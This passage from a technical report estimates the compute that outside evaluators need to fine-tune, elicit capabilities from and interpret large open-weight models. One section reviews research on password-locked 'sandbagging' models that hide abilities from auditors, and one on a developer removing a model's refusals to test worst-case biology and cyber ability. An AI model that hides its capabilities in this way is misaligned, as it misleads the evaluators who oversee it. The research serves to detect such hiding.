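*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that adapters are more sensitive than full fine-tuning to the choice of settings, especially the learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab saw the opposite in reinforcement learning, where adapters worked well over a wider range of learning rates. But it also found that the best learning rate for an adapter is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so an evaluator who reuses the rate from a full run may train the adapter far too weakly. Evaluators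 can avoid this by trying several rates, which is feasible at 7 H100-hours per run.

The other reason is that the two methods change the model differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that they leave the weight matrices with very different mathematical structures. This matters little to an evaluator measuring the best score a model can reach on one kind of task, but it could matter to one who wants to know how a fully fine-tuned model would behave on other kinds of task.

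All these comparisons used models much smaller than a trillion parameters. There is evidence that adapter training works at frontier scale, but no full fine-tuning run to compare it with. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a run that trained a rank-32 adapter on the 2.8-trillion-parameter model for 12 hours on 64 GB300s, a recent NVIDIA chip with 277 gigabytes of memory. The model's score on AIME 2024, a math competition for American high-school students, rose from 43.3% to 76.7% (from 13 to 23 of 30 problems) and was still rising when the run stopped. Some of that gain may have come from the model learning to give shorter answers, because the test cut answers off at 4,096 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong.

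### Reinforcement learning

An evaluator without good demonstrations can still train the model with reinforcement learning if there is a way to score its answers. The model attempts each task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. The updated model then makes a new set of attempts.

One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt only with a group of others at the same task. *DeepSeek-R1*, the 2025 paper on the reasoning model of that name, calculates a weight for each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets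 a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. The method also limits how much any one update can change the model.

If all 16 attempts at a task fail, none scores better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that task. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally.

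Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 steps on the open reference model, with 512 attempts per step and 20,000 tokens per attempt. That is about 10 billion tokens. With 2 FLOP per active parameter for generation and 6 for training, the total is

8 × 32 billion × 10.24 billion = 2.6e21 FLOP ≈ 1,500 H100-hours.

This estimate assumes 50% utilisation throughout. At the 5% assumed for generation in the agent experiment, generation takes about 3,600 H100-hours instead of 360. Adding 1,100 for the updates brings the total to about 4,700 H100-hours, or 12 days on 16 chips. The larger hypothetical model would need about 14,000 H100-hours at 50% utilisation throughout, or 44,000 if generation ran at 5%.

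An adapter would cut the compute for updates by a third but save none on generation, so the total would fall by less than a tenth. Generating the attempts with weights rounded to 4 bits saves more. Feng and Bertoncini found that this let each generating copy of Kimi K3 run on two servers instead of four. The 4-bit copy's output differed from that of the model being trained by about as much as a 16-bit copy's did.

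### Published runs cost far more than the arithmetic

DeepSeek has published enough detail to check such estimates. It first trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning alone, then used what it had learned to build R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training R1-Zero took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each and ran for about 198 hours on 512 H800s. The table compares this run with the Kimi K3 run and the worked example.

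| Run | Active parameters | Attempts | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (*DeepSeek-R1*) | 37 billion | 5.3 million | 101,000 (H800) |
| Adapter on Kimi K3 (LMSYS) | 104 billion | 3,840 | 768 (GB300) |
| Worked example (estimate) | 32 billion | 512,000 | 1,500–4,700 (H100) |

Arithmetic accounts for only a small part of R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours. Before DeepSeek released these figures, Epoch AI estimated that the average attempt was about 4,000 tokens long. At that length, with 8 FLOP per active parameter per token and 50% utilisation, the arithmetic would take about 3,500 H100-hours. Attempts grew longer towards the end of the run, so the true figure may be twice as high. The run therefore took some 15 to 30 times as long as the arithmetic alone would.

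The likely reason is that most of the 512 chips had little to do for much of the time while the longest attempts finished. The model generated 8,192 attempts at a time, enough for 16 steps, so the whole run consisted of 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. For most of the run, an attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long. Writing one that long takes 11 minutes at the 50 tokens per second that Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek's public service, and a round can't end until its longest attempt does.

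Epoch AI's early estimate of the cost of training R1-Zero shows how unreliable arithmetic is for this kind of job. Epoch AI assumed 65,536 attempts per step, 128 times the actual number, yet its estimate of about $1 million was only five times the $202,000 that DeepSeek later reported.

The Kimi K3 run was less efficient still. Its attempts contain at most 16 million tokens, or about 5 H100-hours of arithmetic, but it used 768 chip-hours on much faster chips. The run was a launch-day demonstration that made only 64 attempts per 12-minute step. Larger batches would have made better use of the same chips.

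If the worked example were as inefficient as R1-Zero, it would take roughly 20,000 to 40,000 H100-hours. A small cluster should be more efficient, because waiting for one long attempt leaves 16 chips idle instead of 512. But at 50 tokens per second, 1,000 successive rounds of 20,000 tokens take at least four and a half days on any number of chips, unless the software starts new attempts before the old ones finish. An evaluator should treat 4,700 H100-hours as the compute needed for a run that goes well, and do a short trial before committing to the rest.

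### How little it takes to unlock a hidden ability

The worked examples don't show how much training an evaluator needs. To find out, researchers have hidden abilities in models and then tried to recover them. A password-locked model performs well when a password appears in the prompt and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. Researchers can use the password to measure the model's full ability, then test how much of it an elicitation method recovers without the password.

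Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about 7 billion parameters on several kinds of task. In most experiments, the locked models imitated a model with 1 billion parameters. The table shows their main results and those of Taylor and colleagues, whose sandbagging models were password-locked versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Hidden ability | Training | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
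| Writing code, solving mathematics problems | a handful of demonstrations, often just one | nearly all |
| Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | a few hundred correct answers | most |
| Explaining errors in code | a handful of demonstrations | part, with a large gap remaining |
| Writing code, explaining errors | reinforcement learning, about 26,000–32,000 scored attempts | most |
| Solving mathematics problems | reinforcement learning, same number | much less |
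| Various tests, 70-billion-parameter models | one demonstration, repeated many times | all |

Such training takes very little compute. One demonstration of 10,000 tokens, repeated 100 times, is a million tokens, which would take a tenth of an H100-hour on the open reference model. The 32,000 scored attempts would take about 12 H100-hours if each were 1,000 tokens long, even at the slow generating speed, and about 240 if each were 20,000 tokens long.

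The quality of the examples matters more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on demonstrations from a weaker model, it improved but did not reach its true level, however many they used. This is a problem for tests of abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write good demonstrations. Reinforcement learning is the natural substitute, but it failed when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer by chance, as in mathematics.

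Training on related tasks also helped in some cases. Demonstrations from one locked area of mathematics unlocked the others, even when each area had its own password, but demonstrations from an area that the researchers had not locked had little effect.

The auditing game is closer to an evaluator's real work. In its second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single demonstration exposed the sandbagger that prompting had missed. The other sandbagger hid only its skill at hacking exercises that involved tools. The blue team had enough chips to train it on such tasks but ran out of engineering time to set up the training. Neither training on different tasks nor training the model to stop refusing unlocked the hidden skill. Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration of the right task would have raised the model's score by about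 35 percentage points.

The same game shows that a rise in score after training does not prove that a model was hiding anything. A model that was hiding nothing gained 10 points on a science test from a single demonstration, and the blue team wrongly continued to suspect it. On the hacking exercises, training raised the score by 35 points and the password raised it by only 13, so the training must have done more than remove the lock. This ambiguity is harmless if an evaluator only wants to know the most a model can do, but it is a serious weakness if they want to know whether the model or its developer is being deceptive. By the end of the second phase, the blue team had classified two of the five models correctly.

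Other methods have begun to rival fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested a method that works on a model's activations without changing its weights. The method matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden performance of two models that another group had locked, but only 44% for a third. The paper still ranks fine-tuning as the most reliable of the methods that change the weights.

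These results may not fully carry over to frontier-scale models. Their abilities may be hidden in more complicated ways than with a password, and a model that understood what was happening might resist the training. Greenblatt and colleagues found that very small models locked during their original training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. If a frontier-scale model needed a hundred times as much data, supervised fine-tuning would still take only tens of H100-hours. A lack of compute is therefore unlikely to stop an evaluator from unlocking an ability, as long as good demonstrations exist.

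### Developers' own worst-case tests

An attacker can go further than unlocking and train a model to be better at a dangerous task than it ever was. To find out how far this could go, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the larger version of gpt-oss, with about 120 billion parameters, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before the company released it in August 2025. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend, for example, seven figures in dollars on chip time. At $2 per hour, $1 million buys 500,000 H100-hours, more than three times what DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1.

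Training reduced refusals to nearly zero while leaving the model's general abilities intact. Its biology scores rose substantially, but it still scored lower than OpenAI's closed model o3 in cybersecurity and on every internal biology test but one, where it led by one point. It matched or slightly outscored other open-weight models on most biology tests. In tests that the nonprofit SecureBio helped run, it scored about as high as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with web access.

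OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the fine-tuned model did not reach the level OpenAI calls High. In biology, a model is rated High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. Outside evaluators could fill this gap by fine-tuning them. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training software, which the company describes as leading the field, so an outside group with the same number of chips would probably get weaker results from fine-tuning the same model.

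Few developers have published anything similar. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026) identified no other frontier open-weight model with reported pre-release tests of this kind. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls such tests a necessary step before a developer releases weights, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what the model could do in the worst case.

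A single fine-tuning run also gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that even a standard attack can vary in its learning rate, number of steps and training algorithm, and that there is little shared infrastructure for testing the variants. An evaluator who needs a credible estimate of the worst case therefore has to budget compute for many runs.

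### Unlocking an ability and matching the developer

In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed ways of improving a trained model and found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much compute as the original training. That was a fair description at the time. If it still held, an evaluator with a modest cluster could hope to reproduce nearly everything a developer does to a model after its original training.

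By January 2025, the 1% figure no longer held for reasoning models. DeepSeek used 147,000 H800-hours to turn V3 into R1, including training R1-Zero and preparing data. That was 5.5% of the 2.66 million H800-hours used for V3's original training. Training R1-Zero alone took 3.8%, and raised its score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. Developers of the leading closed models do not publish such figures, so the share today is uncertain, but 1% is no longer a safe basis for planning.

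Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant gain in overall performance, of about 2%, only once it reached 14.4% of the original training compute. They proposed that regulators count fine-tuning towards a model's training compute when it exceeds 15% of the original. Evaluators should not rely on that figure, because reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers gave R1-Zero a much larger gain in mathematics with about a quarter of that share.

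The table applies these shares to the open reference model, using the about 1.65 million H100-hours that Kimi K2's original training took. All the figures are estimates, and none includes failed runs.

| Job on the open reference model | H100-hours | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 11 | 0.0006% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 steps | 1,500–4,700 | 0.1–0.3% |
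| The limit implied by the 2023 claim | 16,500 | 1% |
| Same share as DeepSeek-R1 | 91,000 | 5.5% |
| Threshold found by Pistillo and Villalobos | 238,000 | 14.4% |

The first two rows show the compute needed to unlock an ability that a model already has, and the last two show the compute needed to match a developer's own post-training. The smallest figure, 11 H100-hours, is an afternoon on a borrowed cluster, while the largest, 91,000, would take eight months on 16 chips. The 1% claim therefore still holds for the compute an evaluator needs to unlock an ability, although it is out of date for the compute developers use.

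An evaluator who starts from the finished model seldom needs the larger amount of compute, because the developer has already done the reinforcement learning. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted gains from their own training. An evaluator does need the larger amount when a developer releases only a base model, which has had no training beyond the original run on text. The same is true when an evaluator wants to know what capabilities a well-funded attacker could add in a field where the developer did little training, or what the developer's next version might do.

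Evaluators can sometimes avoid this by training a model to imitate another model's reasoning. After the reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained its base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written-out reasoning from an earlier version of R1. Epoch AI estimated that the examples totaled 6.4 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them twice. The same training would take about 1,400 H100-hours for the open reference model, or about 1.5% of the 91,000. Epoch AI took DeepSeek's result as evidence that a limited amount of fine-tuning on such examples can turn a base model into a competent reasoner, and thought this was probably why companies such as OpenAI keep their models' reasoning private. An evaluator can use this method only if a model at least as strong has already produced the reasoning and its developer lets others see it.

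## Training sparse dictionaries on a model's activations

Fine-tuning can show what a model is able to do, but not why it gave a particular answer. For that, an evaluator has to look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing the answer. These numbers are hard to read. A common explanation is that the model represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of all the numbers, and fits in more concepts than it has numbers by letting the directions overlap slightly.

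A sparse dictionary is an attempt to recover the directions in a model's activations that represent concepts. The dictionary can be larger than the model under study. Simpler tools may answer some of the same questions with much less compute.

### The sparse autoencoder

The main kind of dictionary, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), expresses an activation vector x as a combination of features and then rebuilds the vector from them:

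f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per feature and measures how strongly each feature is present. The function σ sets all but a few of these strengths to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one feature's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets.

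Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained such dictionaries at Google DeepMind on the company's Gemma 2 models, using the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

Researchers use different functions for σ. Lieberum and colleagues used JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero when it falls below a threshold learned for that feature. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, used TopK, which keeps the k strongest features and needs no penalty. The choice affects the budget because, with a penalty, it is hard to predict how many active features a given λ will produce, and researchers may have to repeat the training several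 times to get the number they want.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic showed that the method works on a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries on the model's middle layer and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code and deception. Strengthening or weakening a feature could change the model's behaviour. They also warned against inferring too much from a feature's existence, since a model can have a feature for deception without deceiving anyone.

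### Recording the activations

To collect training data, an evaluator runs the model on a large body of text and saves its activations. Reading 3 billion tokens with the open reference model takes

2 × 32 billion × 3 billion = 1.9e20 FLOP ≈ 107 H100-hours.

A single reading produces the activations of every layer, so recording more layers adds no arithmetic.

The best evidence of the compute needed in practice comes from *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. Goodfire's engineers recorded activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, which has the same dimensions as the open reference model. Each eight-chip server processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten servers finished in six hours, using 480 chip-hours. If the chips were H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s, that is about 4.5 times the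 chip-hours needed for the arithmetic alone.

Even this speed took considerable engineering. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same servers would have taken close to a week. The engineers modified SGLang, an open-source program for running models. To use the chips fully, SGLang merges tokens from unrelated texts into one batch and cuts long texts into pieces, so the engineers had to record which text and position each activation came from. They saved each activation only after the eight chips had combined their partial results, so they didn't have to assemble it themselves.

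The software also had to move the data off the chips without stalling the model. It first copies each activation to a spare area of the chip's memory. One background process then moves it to the server's ordinary memory, and another sorts, compresses and writes it to disk. At 14 kilobytes per token, each server produced about 200 megabytes per second. Recording all 61 layers at the same speed would produce 12 gigabytes per second per server, which could easily exceed what the disks and network can handle.

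Goodfire then trained an SAE on the activations and used its features to steer the model's reasoning as it wrote. The company had already done similar work on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) presents two dictionaries, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics, and describes them as the first made public for a true reasoning model or for any model of that size. Some features corresponded to steps in reasoning, such as backtracking.

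Steering R1 could also mislead an evaluator. Strengthening a feature had little effect until the model had written its usual opening phrase. Strengthening some features too much made the model return to its original behaviour before it became incoherent, so an evaluator who tried only one strength might wrongly conclude that a feature had no influence. Goodfire published the two dictionaries with examples of text that activates each feature, because most independent researchers would struggle to run R1 themselves.

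The training text needs to resemble whatever the evaluator wants to study. For instruction-tuned models, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used prompts collected from users and answers written by the models themselves. At the 5% utilisation assumed earlier for generation, producing 3 billion tokens with the open reference model would take about 1,070 H100-hours, ten times as many as the arithmetic of reading them. An evaluator who has already run a large experiment can reuse its transcripts.

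### Storing activations or computing them again

In 16-bit form, the activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer of the open reference model take up

3 billion × 7,168 × 2 bytes = 43 terabytes.

Goodfire's compressed files came to about 33 terabytes. All 61 layers would take up 2.6 petabytes, or 2,600 terabytes.

Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind stored even more activations for much smaller models, about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) in 32-bit form. They estimated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once. Storage also let them retrain dictionaries with new settings at will. They recommended computing activations during training instead if disk space is limited, the disks are slow, or the researchers know in advance exactly which settings they want.

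An outside group that rents its storage may reach a different conclusion. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, keeping Goodfire's 33 terabytes of activations for a month would cost $660, less than the $960 needed to record them again at $2 per chip-hour. Keeping all 61 layers at 16 bits would cost about $52,000 a month, while recording them again would still cost about $960 if the disks could write the data fast enough. A small group would do better to record one layer, train that layer's dictionary and delete the data before starting the next layer.

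The speed of reading stored activations also limits training, because a dictionary is so shallow that it processes them very quickly. Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than a gibibyte per second to train a single dictionary on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They built a shared server so that several training jobs could use the same data as it was read from disk.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for training dictionaries, reduces storage by rounding activations to 8 bits and compressing them. This shrank one dataset from about 20 terabytes to around 4, but the rounding introduced an error of 12.5%.

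The largest saving may come from reusing activations. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) held the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of distinct activations, from all new ones to a small set repeated 128 times. Their main experiment was 96 training runs on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 131,000 features and up to 1.28 billion tokens of training.

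Reconstruction quality rose quickly as the number of different activations grew, then levelled off. With 1.28 billion tokens of training, the smallest dictionary needed 20 million different activations for its share of variance explained to come within half a percentage point of the best result. The largest dictionary needed 160 million. A run without repeats would use 1.28 billion, which is 64 times as many as the smallest dictionary needed and 8 times as many as the largest needed.

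They summarised the value of repetition with a formula. If U different activations are each repeated R times after their first use, they are worth about as much as

U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

new ones. The constant R* measures how many repeats remain useful, and it shrinks by about 30% each time the dictionary doubles in size. Repetition therefore saves the least where the need is greatest.

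In their longest runs, the number of different activations needed was about 1,200 per feature. If that ratio held for a dictionary of a million features, 1.28 billion activations would be enough for 16 billion tokens of training. For the open reference model, the data for one layer would then take up 18 terabytes instead of 229. That extrapolates to a dictionary eight times as large as any Koriagin and colleagues tested, and their results have other limits:

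- They ran each configuration in the main experiment only once, and did not measure how long training took.
- The saving depends on the text and on the tolerance. Mathematical text allowed a saving of 8 times and Python code 16 times. Halving the tolerance cut the saving for the largest dictionary to 4 times in the 640-million-token runs.
- They tested only dictionaries for single layers.

Explained variance is also a weak guide to whether a dictionary captures the features an evaluator may care about most. If a concept occurs once in 100 million tokens, a set of 160 million activations has about a 20% chance of containing no example of it. Training on the same set repeatedly would not add one, and the gap would hardly affect the average reconstruction error. An evaluator looking for signs of rare behaviour should include text in which it occurs, even if the dictionary's explained variance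 is high.

### Training a dictionary for one layer

The cost of training follows from the 6 FLOP rule. An SAE has two matrices, each with features × width entries, and every token passes through both. Training therefore takes

12 × features × width × tokens.

Lieberum and colleagues used 16 billion tokens for their largest dictionaries, which had 1,048,576 features. The same dictionary for one layer of the open reference model would take

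12 × 1.05 million × 7,168 × 16 billion = 1.4e21 FLOP ≈ 800 H100-hours,

or 50 hours on 16 chips. The dictionary has 15 billion parameters. At 16 bytes each, training it takes 240 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on four H100s with room for the working data. For the larger hypothetical model, the cost would be about 1,800 H100-hours per layer.

The assumed 50% utilisation is realistic, since Lieberum and colleagues reached 50.8% on Google's chips with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. If each activation is used only once, recording activations can take more compute than training the dictionary. Processing 16 billion tokens takes 570 H100-hours by calculation and about 2,500 at Goodfire's speed.

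Training a small dictionary, with 65,536 features, on a billion tokens would take only 3 H100-hours. If 80 million different activations were enough, as in Koriagin and colleagues' runs at that size, recording them at Goodfire's speed would take another 13 H100-hours, and the data would fill just over a terabyte.

Covering the whole model, with a million features at each of its 61 layers, would take 49,000 H100-hours, or about four months on 16 chips. Lieberum and colleagues covered every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. For each layer, they trained separate dictionaries for the output of attention, the output of the rest of the layer and the running total passed to the next layer. Their main release has more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million features in total. It has more than 2,000 dictionaries if versions with different numbers of active features are counted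 separately.

"Gemma Scope" reports that training sparse dictionaries on models with at most 27 billion parameters took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. At 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, 20% of GPT-3's training compute is about 6e22 FLOP, or 35,000 H100-hours.

Some of the compute goes to dead features, which Templeton and colleagues defined as those that stayed inactive over 10 million tokens. In their dictionaries, 2% of features were dead at a size of 1 million, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million, which left about 12 million in use in the largest. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million. They initialised each encoder row to match its decoder column, and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the other features missed. Without such measures, an evaluator could train about three features for every one that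 is used.

### Cross-layer transcoders

An SAE shows which features are present at one layer but not how the model computed them. A transcoder is trained to imitate a layer's feed-forward block, the part that follows attention (in a mixture-of-experts model, the experts). It takes the block's input and predicts its output from a few features. Researchers can then replace the block with the transcoder and trace how features in one layer activate features in later ones.

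A cross-layer transcoder does this for all layers together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the method at Anthropic for this kind of tracing. The features at layer l read that layer's input x_l, as in an SAE:

a_l = σ(W_enc,l x_l)

They can then contribute to the output of layer l and every later layer. The prediction for layer l is a sum over all layers k up to and including l:

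ŷ_l = Σ W_dec,k→l a_k

The loss is the sum of the squared errors over all layers plus a penalty for active features. A concept that persists across ten layers can then be one feature instead of ten, which makes the chains of features shorter and easier to read.

The extra decoders make training expensive. Each feature has one encoder row but a separate decoder column for every layer it writes to, about half the layers on average. The cost is therefore roughly

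6 × tokens × features × width × (1 + layers/2),

where the features are counted over all layers together. The table compares this formula with published figures. Ameisen and colleagues calculated theirs for hypothetical runs at 50% utilisation. Draye and colleagues reported a real run, in which eight H100s took 17 hours.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by ByteDance researchers, measured the time per training step on 128 chips of an unstated type. The table multiplies this time by the number of steps required for the study's 3.2 billion tokens.

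| Run | Model | Features | Tokens | Formula, H100-hours | Published, chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 215 | 210 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,940 | 3,844 |
| Draye and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 1.05 million | 0.3 billion | 19 | 136 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, standard method | Qwen3-8B | 1.18 million | 3.2 billion | 980 | 14,200 |
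| Zhuo and colleagues, faster method | Qwen3-8B | 1.18 million | 3.2 billion | 980 | 4,900 |

The formula agrees with Anthropic's calculations to within 3%, but the real runs took 5 to 15 times as long as it predicts. One reason is the time chips spend exchanging data. The features are spread over many chips, each chip computes part of the prediction for every layer, and the chips must add up these parts at every step. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a cross-layer transcoder needs as much arithmetic per chip as separate transcoders for each layer, but sends L times as much data over the network, where L is the number of layers in the model.

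The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues describe had 30 million features and about 16 billion tokens of training, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The same job on the open reference model would take

6 × 16 billion × 30 million × 7,168 × 31.5 = 6.5e23 FLOP ≈ 360,000 H100-hours.

That is more than a fifth of the compute used to train Kimi K2, and it would take two and a half years on 16 chips. The transcoder would have 6.8 trillion parameters, nearly seven times as many as the model. At 16 bytes each, the parameters would take up 108 terabytes, the memory of about 1,350 H100s. For the larger hypothetical model, a transcoder with the same number of features would have 25 trillion parameters and take 1.3 million H100-hours to train.

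Storage also grows, because training needs both the input and the output of every layer's block. Storing these for 16 billion tokens on the open reference model would take 28 petabytes. Zhuo and colleagues computed activations during training instead of storing the full dataset. They kept a buffer of 163,840 tokens, drew training batches from it at random and refilled it. They used at most 512 tokens from each text so that every batch contained many different texts, which meant discarding much of what the model had processed.

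For the open reference model, training separate transcoders for each layer with the same 30 million features would take about 23,000 H100-hours, a sixteenth as much as a cross-layer transcoder. But Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders did as well or better for the same training compute, because they needed far fewer features. They also stress that less compute-intensive dictionaries, or even the model's own neurons, can give useful results. The open models in the table have no experts, so these runs are weak evidence about how well either kind of transcoder would imitate a layer with 384 experts.

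### Skipping the zeros

Nearly all of the arithmetic in the formulas above involves features that are not active. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, fewer than 300 of up to 34 million features were active on an average token. A standard program still multiplies the inactive features' zeros by the decoder matrix. A sparse kernel, a low-level program for the chip, looks up and adds only the decoder columns of the active features.

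The encoder is harder to speed up, because the program must compute every feature's strength to know which ones are active. Gao and colleagues calculated that only this step must be done in full, so training an SAE could take as little as a sixth of the arithmetic. With that full reduction, the million-feature dictionary would take about 130 H100-hours instead of 800.

Sparse kernels could reduce compute much more for a cross-layer transcoder, because almost all of its parameters are in the decoders. Ameisen and colleagues had not implemented them, but estimated that they could cut compute by a factor of up to half the number of layers. For the open reference model, a reduction that large would take training from 360,000 H100-hours to about 12,000. If the kernels also skipped inactive features when updating the encoder, as Gao and colleagues' kernels do, the minimum would be about 4,000.

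Measured gains are smaller than the theoretical ones. Zhuo and colleagues made training steps 2.9 times faster on a 36-layer model, where the theoretical saving would be 18 times. Part of this gain came from having each chip compute a slice of every prediction instead of a contribution from its own features, so that the chips exchanged only the active features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that sparse kernels give a practical speedup of only about 2 times, because fetching the matrices from memory takes longer than the arithmetic.

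The benefit also depends on σ. Draye and colleagues' library starts with ordinary multiplication and switches to sparse kernels once few enough features are active. Zhuo and colleagues' version of TopK picks the strongest features across all layers together, so the number of active features is the same for every token and sparse kernels can run from the start. This version also left 3% of features dead, compared with 41% for JumpReLU, and explained more of the variance.

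Google DeepMind has described the most extensive engineering for training sparse dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders on every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For dictionaries that span several layers, they used sparse kernels so that the amount of computation grows roughly linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically. They also split the decoders across many chips to fit them in memory.

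They also initialized these dictionaries with features from trained single-layer dictionaries, starting with the earliest layers and skipping any feature from a later layer that duplicated one already chosen. Training then began with many active features per token and gradually reduced the number. The features changed only moderately during training, which suggests that single-layer dictionaries are a good starting point.

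Even so, they released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They also trained crosscoders, which reconstruct the activations of several layers from shared features, for all five models, but on only four layers of each. An outside group could likewise train a dictionary on four layers of the open reference model. With about half a million features per layer and 16 billion tokens, this would take roughly 2,500 H100-hours without sparse kernels. The dictionary's roughly 50 billion parameters would take up 800 gigabytes during training, which would fit on 16 chips.

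### How many features a large model needs

All these estimates depend on the number of features, and nobody knows how many a frontier-scale model needs. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary had to be larger to include features for rarer concepts, and they considered even their largest set of features incomplete. Gao and colleagues found that within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

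Larger dictionaries improve slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted the error of dictionaries for GPT-4 as

0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084),

where C is the compute spent on the dictionary as a fraction of GPT-4's own training. The error is relative to that of always predicting the average activation. Ten times as much compute removes about 18% of the reducible part, and the remaining 0.09 does not go away at any size. One possible reason is that activations contain structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture.

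Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features in a cross-layer transcoder reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%. Their largest transcoder left 27% of the variance unexplained. If the trend continued far beyond the sizes they tested, halving that figure would take about 76 times as many features.

Larger dictionaries also need more training data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training a dictionary on GPT-4 grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. Compute is proportional to features times tokens, so a dictionary with ten times as many features needs about 45 times as much compute. They trained their largest dictionary, which had 16 million features, on 40 billion tokens but did not have enough compute to finish. Templeton and colleagues looked for the lowest loss at a given compute budget, and found that as the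 budget grew, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps.

An unfinished dictionary can miss much of the information in a model's activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their unfinished dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. An evaluator who finds no feature for deception in such a dictionary learns little about whether the model represents deception.

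Adding features to a dictionary doesn't always add concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) considers concepts that take more than one direction to represent, as the time of year might. In its mathematical model, a dictionary can use so many features on these concepts that it learns far fewer concepts than it has features. The paper's evidence on whether real dictionaries do this is preliminary. If they do, adding features would be a poor way to find the missing concepts.

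Both Gemma Scope papers acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality, which would be needed to decide how large a dictionary should be. A billion features is a possible upper scenario for the open reference model. Training a cross-layer transcoder of that size on 16 billion tokens would take 2.2e25 FLOP, or 12 million H100-hours, about seven times what it took to train Kimi K2. But that is only 16 tokens per feature. If the number of tokens grew with the number of features as Gao and colleagues found, training would take nearly 120 million H100-hours.

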